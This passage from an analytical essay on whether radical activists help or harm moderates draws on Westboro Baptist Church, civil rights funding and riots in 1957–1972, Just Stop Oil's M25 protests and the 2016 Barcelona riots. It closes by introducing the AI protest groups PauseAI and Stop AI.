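Barrett-Fox finds support for her argument in what conservatives chose to condemn. In 2000 an interviewer asked Falwell whether Phelps gave the Christian right a bad name. Falwell said no, because "nobody claims kin to that guy", and called him a "certified nut" for telling grieving parents that their son was in hell. She notes that Falwell objected to the placard at the funeral but never said that its message was false. In 1993 the pickets prompted dozens of Topeka clergy to sign a declaration against hatred, but none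 of them represented the city's theologically conservative churches. A wide range of conservative churches publicly disowned Westboro only after it began picketing soldiers' funerals.

*'God Hates'* (Trollinger, 2017), a review of the book that grew out of the dissertation, gives a legal example. The American Center for Law and Justice, a Religious Right group, filed a brief supporting Westboro's plan to picket Shepard's funeral. But when Missouri tried to keep the church away from military funerals, the group sided with the state.

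Trollinger, a historian, accepts the argument about the foil but faults Barrett-Fox for ignoring three decades of good scholarship on evangelicals and fundamentalists. She called Westboro's Calvinism an anachronism that offended evangelicals who otherwise shared the church's condemnation of homosexuality. Trollinger replies that Calvinism was enjoying a remarkable revival among American evangelicals. If he is right, Westboro's doctrine was closer to that of other conservatives than she thought. Tactics would then account for even more of the difference between them, and outsiders would have more excuse for confusing the two.

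In *God Hates, Part Two*, their second interview, Barrett-Fox and Trollinger discuss the objection that "hate the sin, love the sinner" is nothing like Westboro's message. Barrett-Fox answers that gay people do not experience the two teachings differently, because both end in eternal punishment. She considers the Religious Right crueller in some ways, partly because it has more influence. This is a serious moral argument, but it does not settle how Westboro affects the reputation of other conservative Christians. A heterosexual voter with no strong views may see a large difference between a polite pastor and a man shouting at a funeral, even if a gay member of the pastor's congregation does not.

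Her evidence is also about what the Religious Right said and did, not whether anyone believed it. Her account even contains some evidence for the other side. She writes that conservatives denounced Westboro partly to avoid being confused with it, so they probably thought there was some risk of that.

### What opinion polls and two Kansas votes can show

No study appears to have isolated Westboro's effect on the reputation of conservative Christians or on support for gay rights. People who say Westboro mattered rely on the general trend in public opinion. Religion News Service followed Mohler's remarks with a poll finding that the share of Americans who called homosexual behaviour sinful fell from 48% in 2008 to 37% in 2012. Sloat reports in *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias* that support for same-sex marriage rose from 35% in 1999 to 67% in 2018.

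Too much else changed in those years for us to infer much about one small church from the trend. Younger and more tolerant generations were replacing older ones, and more Americans had friends or relatives who were openly gay. Changes in the law also affected attitudes. Because states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, researchers could compare attitudes before and after, and Sloat describes a study that found less anti-gay bias following legalisation. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) likewise reports that policy changes encouraged people to reconsider their views. Opinion also shifted in countries where people knew of Westboro only from foreign news, if at all. In Ireland, for example, voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38% in 2015.

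Two votes in Kansas come closer to a test. In March 2005, Topeka voted on whether to repeal an ordinance that barred discrimination against gay people in city hiring. Phelps, who was known throughout the city, led the petition for repeal. The repeal lost by 53% to 47%, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Anti-discrimination ordinance upheld by Topeka voters*, and Phelps's granddaughter came a distant fourth in a primary against an openly gay council member. The following month, Kansans voted statewide on the constitutional ban on same-sex marriage. Fox was among the ban's leading supporters, Phelps was in the background, and about 70% voted for it.

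These results are roughly what we would expect if voters punished Phelps's proposal and spared Fox's, but the comparison is loose. The first vote was in a single city and the second across a conservative state, and Americans at the time were much more willing to protect gay people's jobs than to let them marry. Topeka might have kept its ordinance no matter who proposed the repeal. The votes do show that living near Westboro had not made opposition to gay rights unthinkable. Nearly half of Topeka's voters took Phelps's side on the ordinance, though presumably few wanted to be associated with him, and Kansas adopted the marriage ban after 14 years of pickets.

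Stigma by association may also not be the right name for what conservatives suffered. If a voter learned what the Southern Baptist Convention taught about homosexuality and disliked it, the convention lost that voter's support because of its own position. Mohler thinks Phelps misrepresented Christian teaching, while Barrett-Fox thinks Phelps stated much of it rudely. The more Barrett-Fox is right, the less of the conservatives' trouble came from Westboro.

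### How a group's reputation can rise while its policy loses

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different outcomes. Barrett-Fox describes how conservative organisations looked beside Westboro, while Esseks and Fontaine describe how people decided whether to oppose gay rights at all. As in the experiment on the Barschel affair, a particular group can gain from the comparison while the wider class it belongs to loses.

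An invented example shows how both could happen at once. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters oppose same-sex marriage and give a moderate conservative group an average rating of 6 out of 10, while the other 45 support same-sex marriage and give the group a 3. Westboro then starts picketing, and everyone rates the moderate group half a point higher because it seems gentler by comparison. But the pickets also repel six opponents of same-sex marriage so much that they change sides and rate the group 3.5, as the other supporters of same-sex marriage now do.

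| | Before Westboro | After Westboro |
|---|---|---|
| Voters against same-sex marriage | 55 | 49 |
| Their rating of the moderate group | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Voters for same-sex marriage | 45 | 51 |
| Their rating of the moderate group | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average rating of the moderate group | 4.65 | 4.97 |

The group's average rating has gone up, but its side has lost its majority. The six defections alone would have lowered the average to 4.47, so the rating rises only if the contrast with Westboro adds more than 0.18 points.

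The timing of each account may also matter. Barrett-Fox finished her dissertation in 2010, when opponents of same-sex marriage had been winning one state vote after another, and it was natural to ask how they managed to seem respectable. By 2014, when the tributes to Phelps's unintended help appeared, those opponents were losing and the natural question was what had gone wrong, although Westboro had behaved in much the same way throughout.

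## Black radicals and the moderate civil rights groups, 1957–1970

To test his view that militants had helped the mainstream civil rights groups, the sociologist Herbert Haines used the groups' accounts, which make donations easier to trace than reputations. In 1984 he published an article about their income between 1957 and 1970, and in 1988 he developed the argument in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*.

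### Seven organisations and their outside income

Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical. The most moderate was the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, education and housing. The NAACP (National Association for the Advancement of Colored People), a mass-membership group known for its court cases, was second. The Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a separate body of civil rights lawyers, was third, and the Southern Regional Council, which did research and trained activists, was fourth. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) was fifth. The most radical were the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which started the Freedom Rides against segregation on buses, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose young members led sit-ins and voter registration drives.

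King can be placed nearer the radical end because, as Haines stressed, radicalism is relative. The NAACP had once seemed radical, and he argued that white people came to support it because more radical alternatives had appeared. In the early 1960s CORE and SNCC were, like King, committed to nonviolence, but their tactics were radical because they broke segregation laws and filled jails.

Haines measured exogenous income, his term for money from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. If radicals were discrediting moderates, the moderates' outside income should have fallen as the radicals became prominent. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, reports that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 and that the movement's total rose dramatically in the 1960s. After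 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell, as donors abandoned these radical groups but continued to fund the cause.

### The new donors

In the 1950s civil rights groups received little money from foundations. The Field Foundation, then the Legal Defense Fund's largest foundation supporter, gave it about $15,000 a year, according to *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014).

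In June 1963 an assassin killed Medgar Evers, an NAACP organiser in Mississippi. Stephen Currier, a philanthropist who had married into the Mellon banking family, then invited wealthy people and representatives of companies and foundations to a fundraising breakfast at the Carlyle, a luxury hotel in New York. Jack Greenberg, who ran the Legal Defense Fund, recalled guests who were strangers to the civil rights leaders and had been largely oblivious to the problems of Black Americans. The guests soon pledged $565,000. Currier's joint fundraising council raised about $1.6 million in all before it disbanded in 1966.

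John Lewis of SNCC remembered that his group received $15,000 from the first breakfast, while every other group got at least $100,000. The donors had given to a common fund, which the organisations divided in proportion to their existing budgets, using a formula devised mainly by the NAACP's Roy Wilkins. SNCC got little because its budget was already small, so the split doesn't show whether donors were rewarding moderation.

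The Ford Foundation, by far the largest American foundation, did choose between groups. Between 1965 and 1970 grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic programme spending to 40%, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The archive's figures come from Ford's records, not from Haines, but they follow his ranking fairly closely:

| Organisation, from moderate to radical | Ford Foundation grants |
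|---|---|
| National Urban League | $600,000 for a headquarters, $1.5 million for housing projects and $375,000 for family planning education (all 1966) |
| Legal Defense Fund | $1 million for a legal aid programme (1966) and $1.15 million for general support (1969) |
| SCLC | $230,000 for training ministers (1967–68) |
| CORE | $475,000 for its Cleveland chapter (1967) |
| SNCC | None |

By 1970 the Urban League was receiving just over $4 million a year from Ford.

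### Contrast and crisis

Haines described two ways radicals could have helped. One is contrast, which experimenters later found using invented activist groups. When Malcolm X, then the best-known critic of nonviolence, visited Selma, Alabama, during King's campaign there in 1965, he said white people might be more willing to listen to King if they realised what the alternative was. Dobson thinks Malcolm X's speeches almost certainly helped the movement in this way, though unintentionally, but the Selma remark shows that he intended it by 1965 at least.

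The other way radicals can help moderates is by creating a crisis. They cause so much disruption that the authorities have to respond, and the authorities prefer to make concessions to moderates. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, as when Staples turned to a milder environmental group. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) likewise list crises that end in the moderates' favour separately from cases in which moderates come to seem less threatening.

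Robert Kennedy's dealings with the movement in 1961 show how this could work. White mobs were attacking Freedom Riders, and the Kennedy administration was under pressure to act. As attorney general, Kennedy urged civil rights groups and foundations to shift effort from protest to registering Black voters, which he expected to provoke less violence. The foundations agreed, and the resulting Voter Education Project offered the groups about $1 million between 1962 and 1964. The groups needed the money, but they did not intend to give up protest, and they knew the South well enough to expect violence over voter registration too. The project also helped the radicals, covering a quarter of SNCC's budget in 1962.

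Ford's staff left more direct evidence of their motives. In a 1965 internal report, Christopher Edley, the foundation's first Black programme officer, presented Ford as a moderating influence that could "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". Riots peaked in 1967, and activists were making new demands in the name of Black Power, which called for Black people to build their own institutions and political strength. Ford's staff tried to strengthen moderates as a counterweight. This is better evidence for Haines's argument than a rise in donations alone, because it shows donors supporting moderates in response to radicals.

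Haines also applied the crisis argument to legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two major laws on poverty and schools during what he called an unprecedented racial crisis. These laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so he counted them as gains that radicals had helped moderates win.

Morgan writes that Haines looked at laws enacted in response to actual and threatened violence by groups such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. But the Panthers formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed. The crisis that led to the Civil Rights Act owed much more to King's campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, when television viewers saw the police use dogs and water cannon on marching children. President Kennedy announced the bill on 11 June, and after his death King and other leaders worked with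 President Johnson to get it through Congress. Because King's organisation helped both to create the crisis and to negotiate its resolution, it is hard to treat the law as something radicals won for moderates.

### Objections to the funding study

Haines had to estimate 46% of the outside income or leave it blank, and his notes on the gaps fill three pages. He said the gaps were mainly in the figures for SCLC and CORE, which had refused to disclose their full finances. His figures for the moderate organisations, whose income he was trying to explain, were thorough. This is a good defence of the finding that moderates gained, but a weaker defence of the finding that radicals lost, which depends partly on CORE's accounts.

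Morgan also asks why Haines chose these seven organisations. Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but his financial analysis includes neither group. Morgan suspects that Haines could not get reliable figures for them. The omission matters less than it might seem, because Haines's argument only requires that these groups were prominent, regardless of how much money they had.

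A more serious problem is that donations could have risen for many other reasons. According to *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli found that foundations had been steadily giving more to social movements since the early 1950s, before SNCC existed, though they still thought most of this giving was a reaction to protest. Ford's giving also rose sharply under a new president, McGeorge Bundy, who arrived in 1966 and called equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. And Currier's guests came to breakfast after the murder of an NAACP man. They could just as well have given out of horror at white violence against moderates as out of fear of Black radicals, and the totals would look the same.

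The radicals' income may also have fallen for another reason. After Congress passed the two major civil rights laws, funding through Currier's council began to decline for all its members, perhaps because some donors thought the job was done. But this cannot fully explain the fall, because Ford's grants to the Urban League kept growing.

More money did not necessarily help the moderates achieve their own goals. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses the term "movement capture" to describe how a funder shifted the NAACP's focus from lynching to education between the 1920s and 1940s. When a moderate group grows because donors want to calm a movement, those donors may also want a say in the group's programme.

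Later researchers have supported parts of Haines's argument. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that the movement was more likely to achieve a desired policy when its organisations used a wider variety of tactics, while a wider variety of goals increased the rate of protest. This fits the idea that lawyers and sit-in activists helped each other, but a movement can use varied tactics without having a radical flank. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 nonviolent campaigns around the world and found no general pattern in whether armed groups fighting for the same cause helped or hurt them.

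### Wasow's study of protests and votes

None of this research shows what white voters thought. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) examines how Black-led protests affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. It uses the Democratic share of the vote in each county as a rough measure of support for Black interests, because the Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights.

Wasow treated a county as exposed if a protest of a certain size took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before an election, since local news might have covered the protest. He counted a protest as violent if protesters used violence, whatever the police did. He followed the same counties over time, so that lasting differences between them could not distort the result, and matched exposed counties with similar unexposed ones. He could not tell from county totals how white people voted, so he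 repeated the analysis in counties that were at least 90% white.

Riots do not happen at random, however, so a county near a riot may have been moving towards the Republicans anyway. To deal with this, Wasow studied the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on 4 April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors, so it prevented some riots for reasons unrelated to politics. He used rainfall to predict which counties would have a riot nearby, then tested whether those predictions were related to the vote in November.

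Suppose, using invented numbers, that dry counties were 20 percentage points more likely than wet ones to have a riot nearby, and that the Democrats did 1.2 points worse in the dry counties. If rain affected the vote only by preventing riots, that 1.2-point difference must come from the additional 20% of dry counties that had a riot nearby. The effect of a nearby riot is then 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or 6 points.

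| Wasow's comparison | Estimated change in the Democratic share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protest nearby, 1964–1972 | +1.6 to +2.5 |
| Violent protest nearby, 1964–1972 | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Violent protest nearby in April 1968, without using rainfall | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Violent protest nearby in April 1968, using rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 |

The rainfall estimates are the most open to doubt. A week's weather covers whole regions, and if the dry regions happened to be the ones turning Republican, the estimates would wrongly count that change as an effect of the riots. To check for this, Wasow tested rain from early April, before the assassination, and from 11 to 30 April, when there were few riots, and found that neither was related to the vote. This makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, because rain falls on different places in different weeks. The direction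 of the effect is more certain than its size, since the Democrats lost votes near riots in the results from every method.

Even a small loss could have mattered in 1968, when Richard Nixon narrowly beat Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had been lead author of the Civil Rights Act. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, giving Humphrey back about two points in the affected counties, and Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. Wasow assumed that King was not murdered but changed only the votes lost to the riots, although much else about that year would have been different if King had lived.

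News coverage probably explains much of the effect, since few voters saw a protest themselves. In newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 protests, the word "march" was about two and a half times as common when protesters were peaceful, and "shot" was about three times as common when they were violent. Reporters still wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers, but turned to disorder once protesters used violence. Wasow also found that violent protests predicted the next day's headlines and speeches in Congress about riots, though a similar test did not show that they predicted public concern about crime and disorder.

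His results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and he acknowledges that a few might have had a different effect or none. Other research he cites found that violent protest in Los Angeles made some voters more liberal on school measures. Ryan Enos, who co-wrote that research, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the destruction and racial politics of the 1960s make comparisons with the present difficult.

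The study does not measure the reputation of moderate groups either. The riots damaged support for the party that had passed the laws the moderates wanted, but someone who voted for Nixon because of the riots may have thought no less of the Urban League, or may even have liked it more.

### Why moderates gained while their allies lost

Haines and Wasow can both be right, because donors and voters have different kinds of power. A few hundred rich people or one foundation can transform a moderate group's budget, whatever the public thinks, while a shift of two points can decide an election. The same riot can therefore frighten donors into supporting moderate groups and voters into supporting Nixon.

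Haines's period also includes two kinds of radicalism, mostly nonviolent disruption and the riots and militancy that came later. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after Birmingham, 48% did. The civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 followed from that period of mostly nonviolent disruption. President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act on 6 August 1965, five days before the Watts riot began in Los Angeles. In August 1967, about 41% named crime, riots and similar problems as the most important. A study that treats 1957 to 1970 as one long rise in radicalism can credit the later militants with laws that Congress had already passed.

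Some legislative progress continued despite the riots. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which became law a week after King's murder, banned much discrimination in housing but also included an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted. The sociologists Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell proposed in 2004 that radicals help moderates most at the peak of a movement, before it has won concessions, and can damage the moderates' image once the movement is in decline. The civil rights case fits this, but tactics changed at about the same time as the movement began to decline, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

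The voters' reaction eventually affected donors too. Part of Ford's grant to CORE in Cleveland paid for a voter registration drive in Black neighbourhoods, and a few months later the city elected Carl Stokes, its first Black mayor. Critics accused Ford of swaying the election. Nixon encouraged scrutiny of liberal foundations after taking office in January 1969, and within a month Congress had opened hearings at which members questioned Bundy closely about the grant. Ford's staff had hoped to steer CORE and SCLC towards "constructive action", but decided that this was not worth the trouble. They gave neither group another grant and funded civil rights litigation instead. Moderates had again gained money through the radicals' notoriety, this time because a donor feared being associated with radicals.

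Some opponents made no such distinction. On 12 August 1966, a member of the segregationist White Citizens' Council wrote to the Ford Motor Company, threatening to boycott any company that gave money to civil rights groups. Bundy had announced the Ford Foundation's new commitment in a speech to the Urban League ten days earlier. The company was independent of the foundation, whose grant to CORE did not become news until almost a year after the letter.

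## Just Stop Oil in 2022 and the Barcelona riots of 2016: surveys before and after

Surveys around two later protests measured opinion of moderates before and after radicals acted more directly than Haines's data on donations or Wasow's data on votes. In Britain, Friends of the Earth, an established environmental group, gained a little support around the time Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. In Barcelona, support for a popular protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points after a series of riots.

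### Four days on the M25

Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 to demand that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 10 November that year, its activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, forcing large sections to close. The Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others* (2025) lists 45 arrests, 708,523 affected vehicles and 50,856 hours of delay. The average delay was only about four minutes per vehicle, but some people missed funerals. Roger Hallam, the campaign's chief theorist, had told recruits that the plan could gridlock the M25 and the roads leading to it. The judges noted that he wanted to force the government to act rather than just persuade it.

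These nonviolent tactics were radical, but the demand was fairly moderate. By mid-2023 the Labour Party, then the main opposition, also opposed new licences. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, participants rated moderates highest alongside a group that combined radical tactics with moderate demands.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, learned the dates of the campaign in advance. On 4 November it had YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people, and 1,415 of them answered again between 14 and 21 November. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, with Simpson among its authors. Social Change Lab's own report gives these average scores:

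| What the survey measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

All four increases were statistically significant. The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

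These increases alone are weak evidence that Just Stop Oil had an effect, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and also put climate change in the news. The study had no control group of people who had heard about the summit but not the protests. Social Change Lab therefore compared people by how much their awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen. Each extra point of increase in awareness was associated with a gain of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth (p = .004) and 0.09 points in support for it (p = .007).

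Even if awareness caused those gains, the effect on the average person was tiny. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, which at those rates would add about 0.03 points to identification and 0.02 to support, roughly a third of each increase in the table. Most of the improvement in Friends of the Earth's standing must therefore have had some other cause, such as the summit. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was also unrelated to willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, by contrast, radical tactics made people more willing to act for the moderate group.

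### Whether awareness can replace a control group

People were not randomly assigned to hear about Just Stop Oil. In Social Change Lab's discussion of an earlier survey, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support*, a researcher acknowledged that climate-conscious people were both the most likely to have heard of the group and the most open to positive shifts.

People also overstate what they have heard of. In the November survey, 92% said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60% also said they had heard of an organisation the researchers had invented. A reader of the report suggested that the survey might have measured how much people wanted to appear informed about the environment, and that people who wanted to appear informed would also say they supported Friends of the Earth.

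Questioning the same people twice deals with part of this problem. Someone who always exaggerates would do so both times, and the exaggeration would cancel out in the calculated change. Repeating the survey doesn't help with anything that changed for some people during those two weeks. A person who followed COP27 closely might have read more about Just Stop Oil and also come to think better of environmental groups. Social Change Lab replied that, if so, awareness should also have been linked to more support for climate policies, and it was not. This is reasonable, but it assumes that climate news affects opinions of policies and of organisations in the same way.

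The survey may also have encouraged respondents to contrast the two groups, as Simpson and colleagues suspected their experiments had. It gave them a short description of each group, including Just Stop Oil's radical tactics, and asked about both.

People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become slightly less supportive of climate policies, but this could easily have been chance (p = .19). The average may hide opposite changes in two groups. As their awareness grew, people who had identified little with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive, while those who had identified strongly with it tended to become more supportive. But this difference was not statistically significant either (p = .14). It was clear only when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness and support instead of changes in them, and that comparison is much more open to the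 objection that informed people differ in other ways.

### Just Stop Oil's later reputation

The November survey covered two weeks of a campaign that lasted three years. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined press coverage and polls up to March 2025, when the group announced it would end its disruptive protests. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience.

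In a small, unrepresentative survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a separate YouGov survey that summer, 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout, but support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell in mid-2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and his colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security caused the fall, since the people who changed their minds were mostly Conservative voters.

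The government tried to use the radicals against a moderate opponent. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because both opposed new oil and gas licences. The comparison may have lost Labour votes, but the party kept the policy, including after it took office in 2024.

Ministers also cited Just Stop Oil when they gave the police and courts more power over protest. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, such as blocking a road. In a 2024 poll, a majority approved of the prison sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to be harsher when a question names this group. Laws that ministers justify by pointing to one unpopular group can restrict other protesters too, although police have so far used these laws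 mainly against Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group did not turn people against climate policy. They consider its effect on the wider climate movement unsettled, and say there is only very slight evidence from real events that radicals help moderates.

### A riot in the middle of a survey

Muñoz and Anduiza happened to be running a face-to-face survey of 1,500 residents when riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016, so *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (2019) could compare answers from before and after the riots. One question asked whether people sympathised with the 15-M movement, also known as the *indignados*, which was popular and almost entirely nonviolent. The movement began on 15 May 2011 with demonstrations against austerity and the political establishment, and its supporters later occupied city squares across Spain.

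The Barcelona riots began over the eviction of a squat. In 2011, activists had taken over a disused bank branch in Gràcia, a central neighbourhood, and used it as a food bank, free shop, library and meeting place for the local 15-M group. A previous city government had quietly paid the owner €65,000 a year in rent to avoid evicting the activists. The new left-wing government stopped paying in January 2016, and police cleared the building on 23 May. Protesters then set up burning barricades, damaged property and fought the police for several nights, and dozens of people on both sides were injured.

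Among people with an opinion, 65% of the 649 interviewed before the riots sympathised with the 15-M, compared with 55% of the 524 interviewed afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Muñoz and Anduiza estimated a fall of about 12 points.

The comparison resembles an experiment because the date of a person's interview had nothing to do with the riots. Interviewers worked across the whole city throughout the survey, so they did not visit sympathetic districts first and hostile ones later. People in the early and late groups were similar in age, past vote, interest in politics and most other respects. Cooperative people might still have answered earlier than reluctant ones, but adjusting for the number of refusals before each completed interview hardly changed the result.

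They also checked whether sympathy was already falling before the riots. They found no clear trend, and dividing the earlier interviews at an arbitrary date produced no comparable drop. Support for other movements did not fall significantly after the riots, as it might have if residents had become tired of protest. Sympathy also fell much more in Gràcia (39 points) than in the rest of the city (9 points), as we would expect if the riots caused the fall, although only 94 respondents lived in Gràcia.

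The study can't separate the effect of the violence from the effects of the eviction, the police response or politicians' comments. The timing suggests that these other factors mattered. Support did not clearly change in the first few days, and the fall became statistically significant only when the researchers included at least five days on each side of the outbreak. People may also have needed time to hear about the riots and connect them with the 15-M. Support had not recovered when the survey ended in early June, but that was less than three weeks after the eviction, which is too short to show lasting stigma.

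### Who turned away from the 15-M

Muñoz and Anduiza expected committed supporters to accept the movement's account that the police were to blame for the riots. They could not ask people interviewed after the riots what they had thought beforehand, so they grouped all respondents by their vote in the 2015 general election.

| Past vote | Sympathy before | Sympathy after | Adjusted change, in points |
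|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party close to the 15-M | 91.9% | 90.2% | −6.8 |
| Centre-left parties | 67.1% | 51.1% | −15.5 |
| Centre-right and right-wing parties | 40.6% | 27.4% | −13.0 |
| None (did not vote, or cast a blank ballot) | 60.0% | 26.1% | −15.5 |

The movement kept most of its core supporters but lost many of the people it might have hoped to win over. The last row includes only a few dozen people, so its large unadjusted fall is weak evidence. The difference between core and centre-left voters is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the appendix, it was significant only at a looser threshold (p < .1), although it reached the usual one when the researchers sorted people by the party they felt closest to.

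If this pattern is general, activists may underestimate the damage that radicals do, because the people around them are the least likely to change their minds. Social Change Lab's tentative finding on polarisation is consistent with this, since any loss of support for climate policies was among people already distant from Friends of the Earth.

### Why the two results differ

| | Just Stop Oil | Barcelona |
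|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Friends of the Earth, a named moderate group | The 15-M movement as a whole |
| What the radicals did | Nonviolent disruption of a motorway | Barricades, property damage and fights with police |
| How separate the radicals looked | A different organisation with a different name | The 15-M's local group had met in the squat |
| Change in support | Up 2.6 points, perhaps mostly for other reasons | Down 10 points, or 12 after adjustment |

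Bless and Schwarz's study of the Barschel affair predicts this difference from the first row alone. People can count rioters with ties to the 15-M as part of the 15-M, and then think worse of the movement. They would count Just Stop Oil as part of Friends of the Earth only if they confused the two, but Just Stop Oil can make Friends of the Earth look mild by comparison. The 15-M also had no membership list, so it couldn't expel anyone. Muñoz and Anduiza doubted that the average citizen could tell a movement's moderates from its radicals, and the forum commenter feared the same confusion.

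The Barcelona survey offers a small test of this explanation, because it also covered the PAH, a separate movement against home evictions. Although the PAH had an obvious connection with a dispute over an eviction, its support rose by about one point. The margin of error was wide enough that it could have lost several points. The article also mentions an exception for movements closely related to the 15-M, though support did not change significantly for any of the three movements in its published results. Still, a neighbouring group with its own name seems to have fared better than the movement the rioters had ties to.

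Violence is the other obvious explanation. Climate Matters reports that Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review found that harm to moderates was more likely when radicals were violent. On this view, moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, but not if it thinks the radicals have crossed a moral line.

German opinion suggests that protest can reduce support for a movement without being violent. Germans' support for the climate movement as a whole fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, according to a More in Common survey described by Clean Energy Wire, and 85% of people disagreed with Last Generation's street blockades. Those two years also included an energy crisis, so the blockades may not explain the whole decline. But the decline fits Joly and colleagues' suspicion that Germans had largely made up their minds about climate activists before the experiment of June 2023.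 The researcher Hendrik Meyer suggested to Climate Matters that blocking cars might offend Germans as deeply as violence offends people elsewhere.

Disruption has had better results in Britain. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, disrupted London for ten days in April 2019, and *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes* (2024) tracked public opinion through the protests. The protests probably raised concern about the environment without polarising people. An accompanying experiment found that news reports could raise or lower support for environmental activism, depending on the source.

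The public also judges the same act differently depending on who does it. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, showed 2,528 people in the Netherlands descriptions of protests by either climate activists or farmers opposed to environmental rules. Disruption and violence generally reduced support for both groups, but farmers got more support than climate activists for the same actions. The difference was largest among right-leaning people with less education and little trust in science and politics. Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference in Britain's Daily Mail, which called Just Stop Oil's activists "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles about them but described people who sawed down traffic cameras in protest at a London pollution charge as activists or vigilantes.

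Friends of the Earth's separation from Just Stop Oil may not be permanent either. When Hallam and 15 others appealed against their sentences in January 2025, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace both intervened, making arguments to the court without being parties to the case. The Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence from five years to four. A charity can defend the right to protest without endorsing a blockade, but opponents could still use the intervention to link Friends of the Earth to Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab had surveyed people more than two years earlier, so its results can't show whether the intervention harmed Friends of the Earth.

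## Threats and violence linked to fear of AI, 2025–2026

Groups that protest against advanced AI are only a few years old, and two of the best known, PauseAI and Stop AI, have names that are easy to mix up. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had a long history and a distinctive name when Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25. PauseAI and Stop AI both had to explain themselves after a threat against employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2025, and again after an attack on the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

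### The range of groups

| Part of the movement | What it wants | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and policy institutes | Varies, from safety research to a temporary halt in development | Research, open letters, advice to governments |
| PauseAI | A pause in developing the most advanced AI | Lawful protests, petitions, lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | Nonviolent civil disobedience |
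| Individuals with no role in any group | Varies | Mostly talk, in rare cases violence |

The first two rows are connected. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI took its name from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a policy institute that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

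Volunteers at PauseAI US, a separate organisation, sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Organisers consult the authorities before a protest, assign someone to keep the pavement clear and reject signs that anyone could read as a threat, such as those showing blood.

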